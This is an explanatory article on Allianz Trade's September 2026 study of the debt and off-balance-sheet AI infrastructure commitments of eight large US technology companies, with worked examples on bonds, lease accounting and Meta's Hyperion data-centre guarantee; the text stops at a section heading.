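# Credit risk at the eight largest US technology companies: Allianz Trade's September 2026 findings on hidden AI debt

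## What Allianz Trade found, and the credit terms needed to read it

In September 2026 the credit insurer Allianz Trade published *The (A)Iceberg Beneath*, a study of the debts and payment commitments of eight large US technology companies: Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. The study found that their total long-term debt rose by 86 percent in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their off-balance-sheet commitments grew faster, from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion within a year. These are signed obligations to pay in future that accounting rules do not yet record as liabilities, and they are mainly for data centres, power and other infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI).

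Allianz Trade then added the commitments to the debt already on the companies' books. This raised the debt burden by nearly 150 percent on average and lowered the companies' modelled credit standing. Allianz Trade still regards a default as remote, but it expects the market value of the companies' bonds to fall.

### The study and its authors

The paper is dated 10 September 2026. Ludovic Subran, Maximilian Bong-Maurer, Ziqi Ye and Alexander Hirt wrote it, all of Allianz Investment Management, part of the German insurance group Allianz. Allianz Trade is the group's credit insurer. A manufacturer that ships $1 million of parts and gives the customer sixty days to pay can insure that invoice, and if the customer goes bankrupt, the insurer covers most of the loss. Allianz Trade calls itself the world's leading insurer of this kind in *Global insolvencies*, its forecast of business failures,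 and says in *The AI boom* that more than 1,000 of its analysts follow AI-related risk.

National press releases followed the paper, and most of the press coverage took its headline number from them. Allianz Trade's *KI-Boom auf Pump* ("AI boom on credit") appeared in Germany on 11 September with $2.6 trillion in the title. The Austrian version, ACREDIA and Allianz Trade's *KI-Ausbau lässt verdeckte Verpflichtungen großer Tech-Konzerne …* (2026), came out the same day and attributes the rise from $573 billion to all eight companies. A Dutch article of 14 September, Analist.nl's *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld*, attributes the same rise to only five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The group's web summary, Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*, mentions only "more than $1 trillion" for the eight. Readers therefore need to know what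 the headline figure includes before they can compare it with ordinary debt.

Allianz Trade's estimate is in line with two others. In November the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of similar obligations at seven companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*). A day later the European Central Bank published an estimate of more than $4 trillion for a different group of eight, which included Broadcom and the AI developer Anthropic but not Apple or SpaceX.

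Allianz is also a very large lender. Allianz (2025) reported managing about €761 billion for its insurance customers at the end of September 2025. Its two asset managers, Pimco and Allianz Global Investors, managed another €2,043 billion for outside clients in the first quarter of 2026, according to Allianz's *Earnings Release* (2026). Pimco put some of that money into the kind of debt the study examines. It held about $18 billion of the $27 billion that investors lent for Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. Pimco's funds were also the biggest buyer of the bonds for an Oracle data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026), the law firm that represented the funds.

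The finance professor Schmedders (2026) writes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that Pimco had cut its Meta and Oracle bond positions by about half by late October 2026. Pimco is still among the largest holders of both bonds and has taken on $4 billion of a SpaceX financing, according to 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

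These holdings give Allianz mixed incentives. If investors act on the paper's warning, the bonds Allianz already owns would lose value, but those it buys next year would pay more. Allianz is still a lender, which is relevant when weighing the paper's argument that lenders earn too little.

### Bonds, spreads and ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. An investor who pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond with 5 percent interest receives $50 a year and gets the $1,000 back at the end. Until then, the investor can sell the bond at the market price. Traders quote that price in cents per dollar of face value, the amount repaid at the end, and a bond priced at 100 cents trades "at par". Bonds have been the main source of borrowed money for the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports in *Financing the AI infrastructure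 boom* that these companies issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most with terms of more than five years.

A corporate bond pays the interest rate of a safe government bond of the same length plus a credit spread, the extra yearly return a lender gets for the risk of lending to a company. Markets measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on 30 October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion, and Meta paid 98 basis points more than the US Treasury on the thirty-year portion, according to the Spanish business school IESE. That is an extra $9.80 a year on a $1,000 bond. For comparison, Allianz Research has put spreads across the broad dollar, euro and sterling markets at 95 to 100 basis points.

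A credit default swap (CDS) lets someone buy protection against a default without owning the bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. In the Allianz study, the average fee for the eight companies rose from about 22 to about 50 basis points in a year, raising the yearly cost of protecting $10 million of debt from roughly $22,000 to $50,000. Both prices are low, but the increase caught Allianz Trade's attention.

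Rating agencies express the same kind of judgment in letters. Moody's scale starts at Aaa and runs down through Aa, A, Baa and Ba to grades for companies in or near default. Below Aaa, each of these letter grades has three steps, or notches, so a company that slips from A1 to A2 has dropped one notch. S&P writes AA+, AA and AA- where Moody's writes Aa1, Aa2 and Aa3. Bonds rated Baa3 (BBB- at S&P) or higher count as investment grade. Many insurers and bond funds have rules that limit what they may hold below this line, so a company that drops the single notch from Baa3 to Ba1 can lose a large share of its lenders. Most of the hyperscalers are rated well above the line, from A to AA, according to IESE Insight.

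Allianz uses the word "notch" more loosely than the agencies do. It reports that counting the off-balance-sheet commitments lowers model-implied credit quality by one to two notches on average, and gives as examples Microsoft's fall from Aaa to A and Meta's from Baa to Ba. On Moody's scale the step from Aaa even to the top of the A range is four notches. The study's notches therefore appear to be whole letter grades, and the modelled decline is a good deal steeper than the headline wording suggests to anyone used to agency ratings. (These are grades that a model implies. No agency has assigned them.)

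A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given day, and the difference belongs to the shareholders. If a company borrows $10 billion, its cash and its debt on the balance sheet both rise by $10 billion. If it instead signs a fifteen-year lease in 2026 on a data centre that opens in 2028, with rents totalling $10 billion, the lease goes onto the balance sheet under US rules only when the building comes into use. For two years the balance sheet shows no debt for the lease, although the contract binds the company as firmly as a loan would. Much of the capacity that the technology companies have reserved in this way will become available between 2027 and 2031.

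### Why lenders and shareholders see the same investment differently

The study opens by comparing how shareholders and lenders fare in the AI build-out. If it pays off, shareholders get the gains and lenders receive only what the company promised them, but lenders share in the loss if it fails.

A made-up company shows how this works. Its business is worth $100 billion and it owes $20 billion, which leaves $80 billion for the shareholders. It now borrows another $30 billion and spends all of it on a data centre. Leaving interest aside, these are some of the ways it could end:

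| Outcome | Value of the whole company | Lenders receive (of $50bn due) | Left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data centre turns out to be worth $90bn | $190bn | $50bn | $140bn |
| It is worth what it cost | $130bn | $50bn | $80bn |
| It is worth nothing | $100bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| It is worth nothing, and the old business shrinks to $40bn | $40bn | $40bn | $0 |

Success adds $60 billion to the shareholders' wealth but nothing to the lenders'. In the third row the lenders are still repaid in full, but the company's leverage, here its debt relative to the value of its assets, has risen from 20 to 50 percent. The lenders' cushion against losses has shrunk, so a buyer of their bonds would now want a higher spread. Lenders most fear the last row, where the company is worth $40 billion. Those who lent the first $20 billion would have been safe if it had not borrowed again. A long lease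 can harm lenders in much the same way, since rent and interest are paid from the same cash.

Lenders accept this bargain for compensation that Allianz Trade criticizes as low: under 1 percent a year on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year bonds. These figures make sense only as the spread over government debt, though Analist.nl presents them as the return on the bonds. The full yield on US investment-grade bonds is much higher, near 5.2 percent, according to Subran, Ye and Hernandez Ortiz in another Allianz paper, *Credit risk relocated, not removed*.

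The asymmetry is less strict for a lender who sells early. The Hyperion bonds came to market at par in October 2025 and within about a week traded above 110 cents on the dollar, which gave Pimco a paper profit of roughly $2 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt* (2025). But a bond's price, unlike a share's, can rise only so far, because whoever holds the bond at maturity is repaid only 100 cents on the dollar.

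Markets had begun to treat the two groups differently some months before the study. In May 2026, *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?* (Karoui, 2026) found that sentiment towards technology shares had improved during the quarter while hyperscaler bonds lagged the rest of the investment-grade market. Karoui writes for Pimco, so this is a second opinion from within Allianz Trade's own corporate group, but the price data came from the open market.

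### Two ways to lose money on a bond

The first is default, in which the company misses a payment or goes bankrupt and its lenders recover only part of what it owes them. The study calls this risk remote for the eight, with good reason. Allianz Global Investors' *The Age of AI Disruption* puts the five leading hyperscalers' liquid cash and investments at about $350 billion and their expected 2026 cash flow from operations at about $725 billion. Capital spending has to come out of that money, but companies with incomes on this scale can take heavy losses on AI and still pay their lenders. Allianz Trade thinks a technology giant with several lines of business could absorb a $50 billion loss and keep operating.

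Spread risk can cause a bondholder to lose money even if the company never misses a payment. Suppose the ten-year bond above was bought at par and pays 5 percent interest, of which one percentage point is spread. If investors grow more nervous and demand a spread of two points, a new bond from the same company has to pay 6 percent, and nobody will pay full price for the old one. Its price falls to about 93 cents on the dollar. A thirty-year bond with the same interest would fall to about 86 cents, because its buyer would receive the lower rate for longer. An investor who holds the bond until it matures still receives every dollar on time, but one who has to sell earlier takes the loss, as do the clients of a fund that values its holdings at market prices every day.

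A thin spread offers little protection against this. On the ten-year bond, each widening of 10 basis points lowers the price by roughly 0.8 percent, most of a year's compensation for a lender earning a 1 percent spread. Subran and his co-authors reach a similar figure for the whole US investment-grade market in the other Allianz paper. They calculate that the full yield can largely offset a widening of 30 to 50 basis points, but the part that pays for credit risk covers only about 10.

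The Oracle bonds from Michigan are an example of a larger move. They were issued at 98.7 cents on the dollar and, Yang reports, traded at about 88 by late October 2026, a loss of around 11 percent in roughly half a year with no default. Worry about Oracle may not explain the whole fall. Schmedders attributes the drop in AI bond prices to the volume of new debt coming to market, and a rise in government bond yields would also lower prices. Spreads respond to supply and investor mood as well as to the borrower's finances, so they can widen sharply while the chance of default hardly changes.

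Allianz Trade's managers distinguished repricing risk from default risk when they presented the study. Michael Kolb, the head of ACREDIA, told Austrian investors that the main danger was continued repricing of the bonds, not a near-term default. Johan Geeroms, who directs risk underwriting for Allianz Trade in the Benelux countries, told Dutch pension funds much the same and added that investors were not earning enough for a worsening credit profile.

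Whether they are right depends on a series of judgments, each of which relies on the one before. An analyst has to count the obligations and then decide which ones act like debt, because a contract to buy electricity may not bind a company as tightly as a bond does. The analyst needs those answers to measure how far each company is from default and to see which of the eight have weakened most. The analyst can then check the results against the agencies' ratings and the prices of bonds and credit default swaps. The future cost of financing the build-out depends on the results of those comparisons.

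## Counting the obligations: what the $2.6 trillion contains

Companies listed in the United States file three short quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and a full annual report (Form 10-K) with the market regulator each year. A count of a company's obligations starts with the balance sheet, which lists its recognised debt, meaning borrowing and lease liabilities. The rest come from the notes to the accounts. These give the rent due under uncommenced leases, which are signed leases on buildings or equipment that the tenant does not yet control. They separately disclose purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy chips, power, cloud capacity and other goods and services in future. They also list guarantees, often stated as the most the company could have to pay.

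### Recognised debt and the 86 percent rise

Allianz Trade's summary gives no dollar total for the 86 percent rise in long-term debt and no breakdown by company. Bond sales in the twelve months to mid-2026 give a rough idea of both.

*After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P Global counted $225 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia in the first half of 2026. That was almost eleven times the total a year earlier, which implies that the same group sold only about $21 billion in the first half of 2025. The BIS put hyperscaler bond sales for all of 2025 at a little over $100 billion, which leaves roughly $80 billion for the second half. New bonds in the twelve months that Allianz Trade covers therefore came to about $300 billion. If they account for the entire 86 percent rise, the eight companies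 owed about $350 billion in mid-2025 and $650 billion a year later.

This estimate is approximate because S&P, the BIS and Allianz Trade each cover a slightly different group, and the calculation ignores bank loans and repayments. It agrees fairly well with a figure from Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, who said in November that the seven largest AI companies would probably have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). If bond issuance reaches the $400 billion S&P projects for the year, the second half would add $175 billion, raising the $650 billion to about $825 billion.

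IESE lists some of the largest bond sales. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and another $30 billion in February 2026. Meta raised $30 billion in October 2025, and Alphabet raised $25 billion in November. Measured against a starting debt of $350 billion, Oracle's two sales would account for about 14 of the 86 percentage points, Meta's for 9 and Alphabet's for 7. The remainder includes a hundred-year bond sold by Alphabet and the largest corporate bond sale in history, by Amazon.

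SpaceX's share is harder to estimate because neither S&P nor the BIS gives a separate figure for it. On the same starting debt, each $10 billion that SpaceX borrowed during the year would add about three percentage points to the group's growth. The effect would be larger if Allianz Trade had no figure for SpaceX in mid-2025 and counted all of its mid-2026 debt as new. Allianz Trade does not explain in its summary how it treated SpaceX's mid-2025 debt.

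Even "debt on the balance sheet" can mean different things. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei put it at $1.35 trillion in July 2026 for only five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). That is about twice the estimate above for all eight companies, so Nikkei must have counted other liabilities besides long-term borrowing, probably including rent due on leases already in force.

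### The notes to the accounts: Meta as a worked case

The obligations Meta discloses in the notes to its accounts are now much larger than the debt on its balance sheet. In the note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), Meta reported $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet started on 31 March. These leases cover data centres, space in other companies' data centres and some network equipment. They start between 2026 and 2036 and last up to thirty years. Meta also reported $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contractual commitments.

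Three months later both amounts had grown by about half. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* gives the June figures from Meta's 30 July filing, in which the company also disclosed data-centre leases signed after the quarter ended.

| Meta, $ billion | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommenced leases | 182.88 | 278.99 |
| Non-cancelable contractual commitments | 237.67 | 349.31 |
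| Total | 420.55 | 628.30 |
| Further leases signed in July | – | about 68 |

Meta had $52.56 billion of uncommenced leases in June 2025, according to the data site OpenCapital, so the amount grew more than fivefold in a year. The July leases alone are worth more than the June 2025 total.

BTW Media reports that most of the $349.31 billion is for cloud capacity from other companies and for servers, data centres and other technical infrastructure. Some of it is for hardware at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, so not all of it is AI spending.

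A full count would also include Meta's guarantees. The most important kind in data-centre financing is the residual value guarantee, under which a tenant promises to pay the difference if the lease ends and the leased asset is worth less than an agreed amount. Meta's maximum payment under such a guarantee differs in kind from the rents in the table, because Meta may never have to pay any of it.

### How the published totals compare

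Nikkei put Meta's off-balance-sheet obligations at about $420 billion, nearly three times its reported debt, according to The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt*. This almost exactly matches the March total in the table above, so Nikkei seems to have added the uncommenced leases to the contractual commitments at full value. Its total for the five companies was $1.65 trillion, about eight times the figure four years earlier. Four of the five had not yet published second-quarter results, and Nikkei warned that the total could rise, in a passage quoted in MacroBusiness' *AI CDO anyone?* (2026). Meta's part of the total alone rose by $208 billion that quarter.

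In February 2026 the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future rents at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). The other $307 billion was for leases that had already begun and were therefore on the balance sheet. By July Moody's count was $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centres still under construction. The $1.2 trillion is probably an update of the $969 billion, and so includes leases already in force, because unfinished data centres make up 68 percent of it, the same share that leases not yet begun had in February. Ma, however, describes the whole $1.2 trillion as off-balance-sheet.

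In September, Moody's used a broader definition and found about $2.8 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations at the five companies, up from $350 billion in 2023 (杨, *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*). The total included $1.57 trillion of purchase commitments, more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and $137 billion of guarantees.

Another US rating agency, KBRA (2026), added the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom to the five and reached $3.2 trillion in August. The Fed's November count covers the same seven companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the European Central Bank (ECB) added Anthropic to these seven. The most recent figure, from *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), covers only leases at the original five.

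| Count | Companies | Date of figures | Items included | Total | Discounted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February (Shaping Tomorrow) | 5 | End of 2025 | Uncommenced leases | $662bn | No |
| Nikkei, July (Ma) | 5 | Mostly March 2026 | Uncommenced leases, purchases | $1.65tn | Apparently not |
| KBRA, August | 7 | Mid-2026 | Leases, purchases, construction, cloud capacity, guarantees | $3.2tn | No; gross amounts |
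| Allianz Trade, September | 8 or 5 | Mid-2026 | Leases, purchases including power | about $2.6tn | Not stated |
| Moody's, September (杨) | 5 | 2026 | Uncommenced leases, purchases, guarantees | about $2.8tn | Leases apparently not |
| Fed, November (Lichtenberg) | 7 | Mid-2026 | Uncommenced leases, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | over $3tn | No |
| ECB, November (Lichtenberg) | 8 | Mid-2026 | Off-balance-sheet commitments | over $4tn | Not stated |
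| Sean, November | 5 | November 2026 | Uncommenced leases | about $1.3tn | Not stated |

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different items and dates. Uncommenced leases at the five companies were $662 billion at the end of 2025. Subtracting purchases and guarantees from Moody's September total puts them at about $1.1 trillion, and they reached $1.3 trillion by late November. Three companies held most of them in the middle of the year. Microsoft had $329.1 billion at the end of June, according to BTW Media, Meta had $279 billion, and The Next Web puts Oracle's future leases at $260 billion. Subtracting these from the $1.1 trillion leaves a little over $200 billion for Amazon and Alphabet together.

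Purchase commitments grew faster than leases. Moody's counted $528 billion of purchase commitments in 2025, and that figure had roughly tripled by September 2026, accounting for about two thirds of the increase in Moody's total. Guarantees also rose, from $51 billion. Commitments at KBRA's seven companies also grew quickly, rising more than fivefold from $575 billion at the end of 2024, while the companies' capital expenditure grew about 2.4 times, according to KBRA's *AI Credit*.

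The gap between the two central banks' totals is harder to explain. Their lists of companies differ only by Anthropic, but the ECB's total is about $1 trillion higher. Lichtenberg notes that their methods also differ, and the totals alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from the methods and how much from Anthropic's commitments.

### Which companies the $2.6 trillion covers

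The German and Austrian releases attribute the $2.6 trillion to eight companies, while the Dutch account attributes it to five. This does not look like a mistake, because Analist.nl names the five for the off-balance-sheet total and then lists all eight for the 86 percent rise in debt.

The other counts fit the Dutch version better. Moody's $2.8 trillion for the same five companies includes $137 billion of guarantees, which Analist.nl does not mention when it describes Allianz's total. Without the guarantees, Moody's figure is less than $2.7 trillion, close to Allianz's. If the $2.6 trillion covered all eight companies, it would also include Nvidia's purchase commitments, which The Next Web puts at $119 billion, and whatever Apple and SpaceX have signed. That would leave less than $2.5 trillion for the five, over $300 billion below Moody's $2.8 trillion.

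The releases could still be right. Allianz Trade may have left out some purchase contracts that Moody's counted, and none of ACREDIA, Allianz Trade or Analist.nl gives amounts by company. The starting figure of $573 billion does not settle the question either, because KBRA's nearly identical $575 billion covers seven companies and dates from about six months earlier. Until Allianz Trade publishes a breakdown by company, it is safest to treat $2.6 trillion as a figure for the five hyperscalers that may also include commitments from the other three.

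Allianz's web summary gives a figure of "more than $1 trillion", mostly for data-centre leases that have not begun and long-term agreements for computing and power. This figure and the $2.6 trillion probably measure different things, since few people would describe $2.6 trillion as "more than $1 trillion".

The same summary describes the leases as "equivalent to 150% of debt", which is some evidence for this. On the estimate above, the eight companies had about $650 billion of recognised long-term debt in mid-2026, so 150 percent would be $975 billion, while the full $2.6 trillion would be 400 percent. The models in the study may therefore add mainly leases, worth around $1 trillion, while the releases report the resulting 150 percent increase alongside a much larger headline total. The match is not conclusive, because Allianz's 150 percent is an average across companies and a few outliers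 could change it substantially.

If this reading is right, the weaker credit quality in the study results from about $1 trillion of obligations, and counting the purchase contracts too would weaken it further. If the models already include the whole $2.6 trillion, the study's result already reflects those contracts.

### Where a count can go wrong

Double counting is easiest with special purpose vehicles, the separate legal entities that own and finance a single project. In the usual arrangement, according to the BIS, a vehicle backed by several investors borrows money to buy or build a data centre. A technology company then signs a lease, and its rent repays the vehicle's lenders. Meta's Hyperion data centre works this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the venture that borrowed the $27 billion, and Meta is the only tenant. An analyst who adds the $27 billion to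 Meta's future rents counts much of the same money twice.

Double counting can also occur between companies on the same list. Suppose Meta agrees to rent $10 billion of computing capacity from Oracle, and Oracle leases a data centre for $6 billion to supply it. Each amount belongs in an assessment of the company that owes it, but the combined $16 billion is more than the group will pay to outsiders, because Meta's $10 billion goes to Oracle. The ECB's total is especially prone to this because Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from other companies in the sample.

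An analyst who combines figures from different dates can count the same lease twice. A lease moves from the notes to the balance sheet once the data centre opens. Adding the uncommenced leases in Meta's March filing to the lease liabilities in its June filing therefore double-counts every lease that began in between.

Another common mistake is to add future payments at full value to present debt. Today, a payment due in *t* years is worth its amount divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly interest rate. In the earlier example, a company signs a fifteen-year lease in 2026 on a data centre that opens in 2028, with rents totalling $10 billion. At 5 percent interest, with equal payments at the end of each year, those rents are worth about $6.3 billion in 2026. If the same $10 billion were spread over thirty years, it would be worth about $4.6 billion.

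Bonds appear on the balance sheet without their future interest. A fifteen-year, $10 billion bond at 5 percent costs the borrower $17.5 billion in interest and repayment, but the balance sheet shows about $10 billion. Comparing that $10 billion with all the future rent on a lease makes the lease look too large. This is why the Fed warns that its $3 trillion is "not directly comparable" with debt. The Next Web makes this mistake when it adds Nikkei's two totals and concludes that investors see less than half of the five companies' leverage. The overstatement is smaller for purchase contracts that fall due within a few years.

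Accounting estimates can change reported capital expenditure, so it is not a reliable substitute for counting the obligations. Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, effective July 2026. A 15-year lease now covers 60 percent of a data centre's estimated life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as ordinary rentals instead of purchases on credit. This lowers its reported capital expenditure for 2026 from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion, although management expects to invest as much as before, according to BTW Media.

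The word "hidden", which Allianz Trade and Nikkei both use, is also misleading. The companies publish these amounts every quarter, and US accounting rules allow them to be kept out of recognised debt. The Next Web compares the practice to that of Enron, the energy company that used special purpose vehicles to conceal debt before it collapsed in 2001, but it also quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who points out that Enron's offence was hiding its vehicles. Vehicles are also a smaller item here than leases and contracts. Meta's Hyperion vehicle has $27 billion of debt, while Meta's March accounts show $420 billion of leases and contracts.

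The companies leave out detail. Microsoft, for example, does not disclose who its landlords are, how much of the $329.1 billion begins each year or what part depends on future conditions. A lender therefore cannot work out from the total when the payments will fall due.

Some commitments are firmer than others. Meta describes its contractual commitments as non-cancelable, and the take-or-pay contracts in the Fed's count require the buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. Other orders allow the buyer to cancel, sometimes for a fee, and a guarantee requires payment only if the event it covers occurs. Barr called the Fed's $3 trillion a "potential maximum", and Moody's expects that some of its $2.8 trillion will never lead to a cash payment. KBRA recommends analysing fixed, debt-like obligations separately from operating and capacity commitments and from guarantees, because they depend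 differently on demand, timing and the right to cancel.

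## Deciding which commitments act like debt

A commitment acts like debt if the company must pay a set amount on a set date even when its investment in AI fails. Allianz writes that all the off-balance-sheet commitments of the eight companies "behave like debt", whereas KBRA calls such commitments "not economically uniform". An analyst who leaves out purchase contracts arrives at a much smaller debt figure, because these contracts make up more than half of Moody's September total. Accounting rules are a useful starting point, but they determine only whether a company owes the money yet.

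### When a lease becomes a liability

Sean explains that a lease goes on the balance sheet on its commencement date, the day the landlord hands over a finished building with working cooling and power. The tenant then records a liability for the rent and an asset for its right to use the building.

In *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Moody's accounting analyst David Gonzales says the hyperscalers have not "avoided a liability through structuring". Between signing and handover, they have not yet received what they will be paying for.

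When a lease begins, the company records the discounted value of the future rent as a liability, so the liability is smaller than the amount in the notes. At a 5 percent discount rate, the fifteen-year, $10 billion lease from the earlier examples would enter the balance sheet in 2028 at about $6.9 billion.

Microsoft's accounts show the same effect on real leases. In June 2025, Microsoft had $60.5 billion of payments left on its finance leases, which resemble purchases on credit, and recorded them at $46.2 billion, 24 percent less (Microsoft, 2025). It had $25.5 billion left on its operating leases, which are ordinary rentals, and recorded them at $22.9 billion, 10 percent less. Later payments are discounted more, so the finance leases probably had longer to run. A year later, Microsoft reported $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started. With the same 24 percent reduction, they would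 appear on the balance sheet at about $250 billion.

Finance leases and operating leases both count as liabilities once they begin, so Microsoft's longer estimated building lives do not keep any leases off the balance sheet.

### Renewals, guarantees and the gap between them

Many data-centre leases give the tenant an option to renew. The lease liability includes rent for the renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) interprets this as more than 70 percent certain. The rule rarely caused trouble when US data-centre leases ran for 10 to 15 years, because tenants had clear economic reasons to renew and so included the renewal rent in the liability.

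AI has shortened the leases. The main equipment in a data centre lasts only four to six years, so a tenant that renews must usually also pay for new hardware, which is a much bigger decision than paying the rent. A company can reasonably say in 2026 that it does not know what it will want in 2033. Some options do count as reasonably certain to be exercised. Alphabet judged that a purchase option in its leases met this standard and included it in the $42.6 billion of future lease payments it disclosed in the third quarter of 2025.

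Short leases are risky for the landlord, who has to borrow billions for a specialised building that the tenant may leave after a few years. The tenant often solves this problem by giving a residual value guarantee.

US rules treat this promise more leniently than most others. A company that guarantees another company's debt generally records the guarantee at fair value from the start, but a company that gives a guarantee as part of its own lease records an expected payment only once that payment is "probable".

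Moody's argues that the two tests together can leave both possible payments unrecorded, even though the tenant must either renew or leave. Suppose a tenant sees a 60 percent chance that it will renew. That is below the 70 percent threshold, so the liability excludes the later rent. The 40 percent chance of leaving is too low to count as probable, so the liability also excludes the guarantee.

The size of this gap depends on what "probable" means, and Moody's gives no percentage for it. If it means more than 50 percent, neither payment appears when the estimated chance of renewal is between 50 and 70 percent. If it means more than 70 percent, the gap runs from 30 to 70 percent.

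Gonzales's defence of the companies does not address renewal rents and guarantee payments. These can stay off the balance sheet for years after the data centre opens, whereas an uncommenced lease goes on the balance sheet at handover. Moody's therefore says it may add its own estimate of the likely cash payments to a company's adjusted debt.

### Hyperion: what Meta would owe

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana combines a short lease with a large guarantee. Meta put land and unfinished buildings into its joint venture with Blue Owl in return for a 20 percent share. S&P rated the venture's bonds A+, one notch below Meta's AA-, according to 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元"表外担保"暗藏在脚注里* (2026).

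The leases begin in 2029. Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent for the first four years and can renew for a total of up to 20 years. When it announced the venture, Meta said this arrangement gave it "long-term strategic flexibility". In return, it guaranteed the value of the data centre for the first 16 years of operation. The guaranteed amount, or threshold, starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

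Lenders needed the guarantee because rent during the first term, at about $3.1 billion a year, adds up to less than half of the $27 billion they lent. They can recover the rest only if Meta renews or pays under the guarantee, or if the venture finds another tenant or a buyer. The threshold starts slightly above the amount of the debt.

If Meta leaves, it pays the threshold minus the data centre's market value at that time, or nothing if the value is higher. The table assumes that the rent stays the same, that the threshold is still $28 billion, and that Meta decides in 2033, after one four-year term.

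| Meta's decision | Value of the data centre | Rent for first four years | Later rent | Guarantee payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renews for four years | Any | $12.3bn | $12.3bn | None yet | $24.6bn |
| Renews up to the full 20 years | Any | $12.3bn | $49.2bn | None | $61.5bn |
| Leaves | $28bn | $12.3bn | None | None | $12.3bn |
| Leaves | $14bn | $12.3bn | None | $14bn | $26.3bn |

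The $14 billion payment is a high estimate, because the threshold will have fallen by 2033. Meta does not disclose in its filings how fast it falls. If it fell by the same amount each year and reached zero after 16 years, it would be $21 billion after four years, and Meta would owe $7 billion.

The guarantee also affects whether Meta would renew. If the data centre's value halved while the threshold was still $28 billion, Meta would pay $14 billion to leave, or $12.3 billion to keep the data centre for another four years. A slump in AI would give Meta a reason to leave but would also make leaving expensive. Renewing would only postpone the problem, because the guarantee would still apply at the next decision, although with a lower threshold.

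Very little of this will appear as debt. At the end of 2025, Meta judged that a payment under the guarantee was not probable and recorded no liability for it. When the leases begin, the four years of rent will appear on the balance sheet as a liability of about $10.9 billion, again assuming 5 percent interest. If Meta were reasonably certain to stay for 20 years, the liability would be about $38 billion.

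The $27 billion of borrowing is a better measure for a credit judgment than the $10.9 billion. Meta will probably repay most of that borrowing through its rent or its guarantee, and S&P's rating of the debt, only one notch below Meta's own, suggests that it takes a similar view. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

### Why purchase commitments stay in the notes

A company that orders chips records neither the chips nor the bill until the supplier delivers, 董 explains in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Until then, the supplier still owes the chips and the buyer still owes the money, so neither has a completed claim on the other. Retailers treat orders for next season's stock the same way.

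Whether a purchase commitment acts like debt depends on what the analyst is measuring. Suppose a company has agreed to pay $10 billion for chips, and their market price falls by 40 percent before they arrive. The company still needs $10 billion in cash on the delivery date, but it loses only $4 billion because it receives chips worth $6 billion. An analyst would count the full $10 billion when judging whether the company will run short of cash, and only the $4 billion loss when judging whether its assets still cover its debts.

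Cash is becoming the more pressing concern at Meta. In March 2026, *Commitments and Contingencies* put the company's contractual payments due in 2027 at $47.65 billion. This rose to $81.7 billion by the July filing and $121.4 billion by October, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Meta's non-cancelable contracts totaled $454.5 billion in October, compared with about $81 billion of long-term debt on its balance sheet.

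The terms of these contracts differ widely. Under one multi-year purchase agreement, Meta had to set aside $5 billion of money-market funds until it meets its obligations, much as a borrower pledges collateral. Another contract commits Meta to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but the amount falls if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. Meta has also signed renewable-energy contracts of three to 25 years with no minimum volume, so it pays only for the power it buys.

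Long-term cloud contracts are the hardest to classify. A company can lease a data centre or sign a take-or-pay contract for computing from one that another company runs, and either may commit it to ten years of payments. It records the lease as a liability at handover, but it generally treats the cloud contract as a service and records the cost only as it receives the computing. Two companies with nearly the same obligations can therefore report very different amounts of debt.

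### When the leases reach the balance sheet

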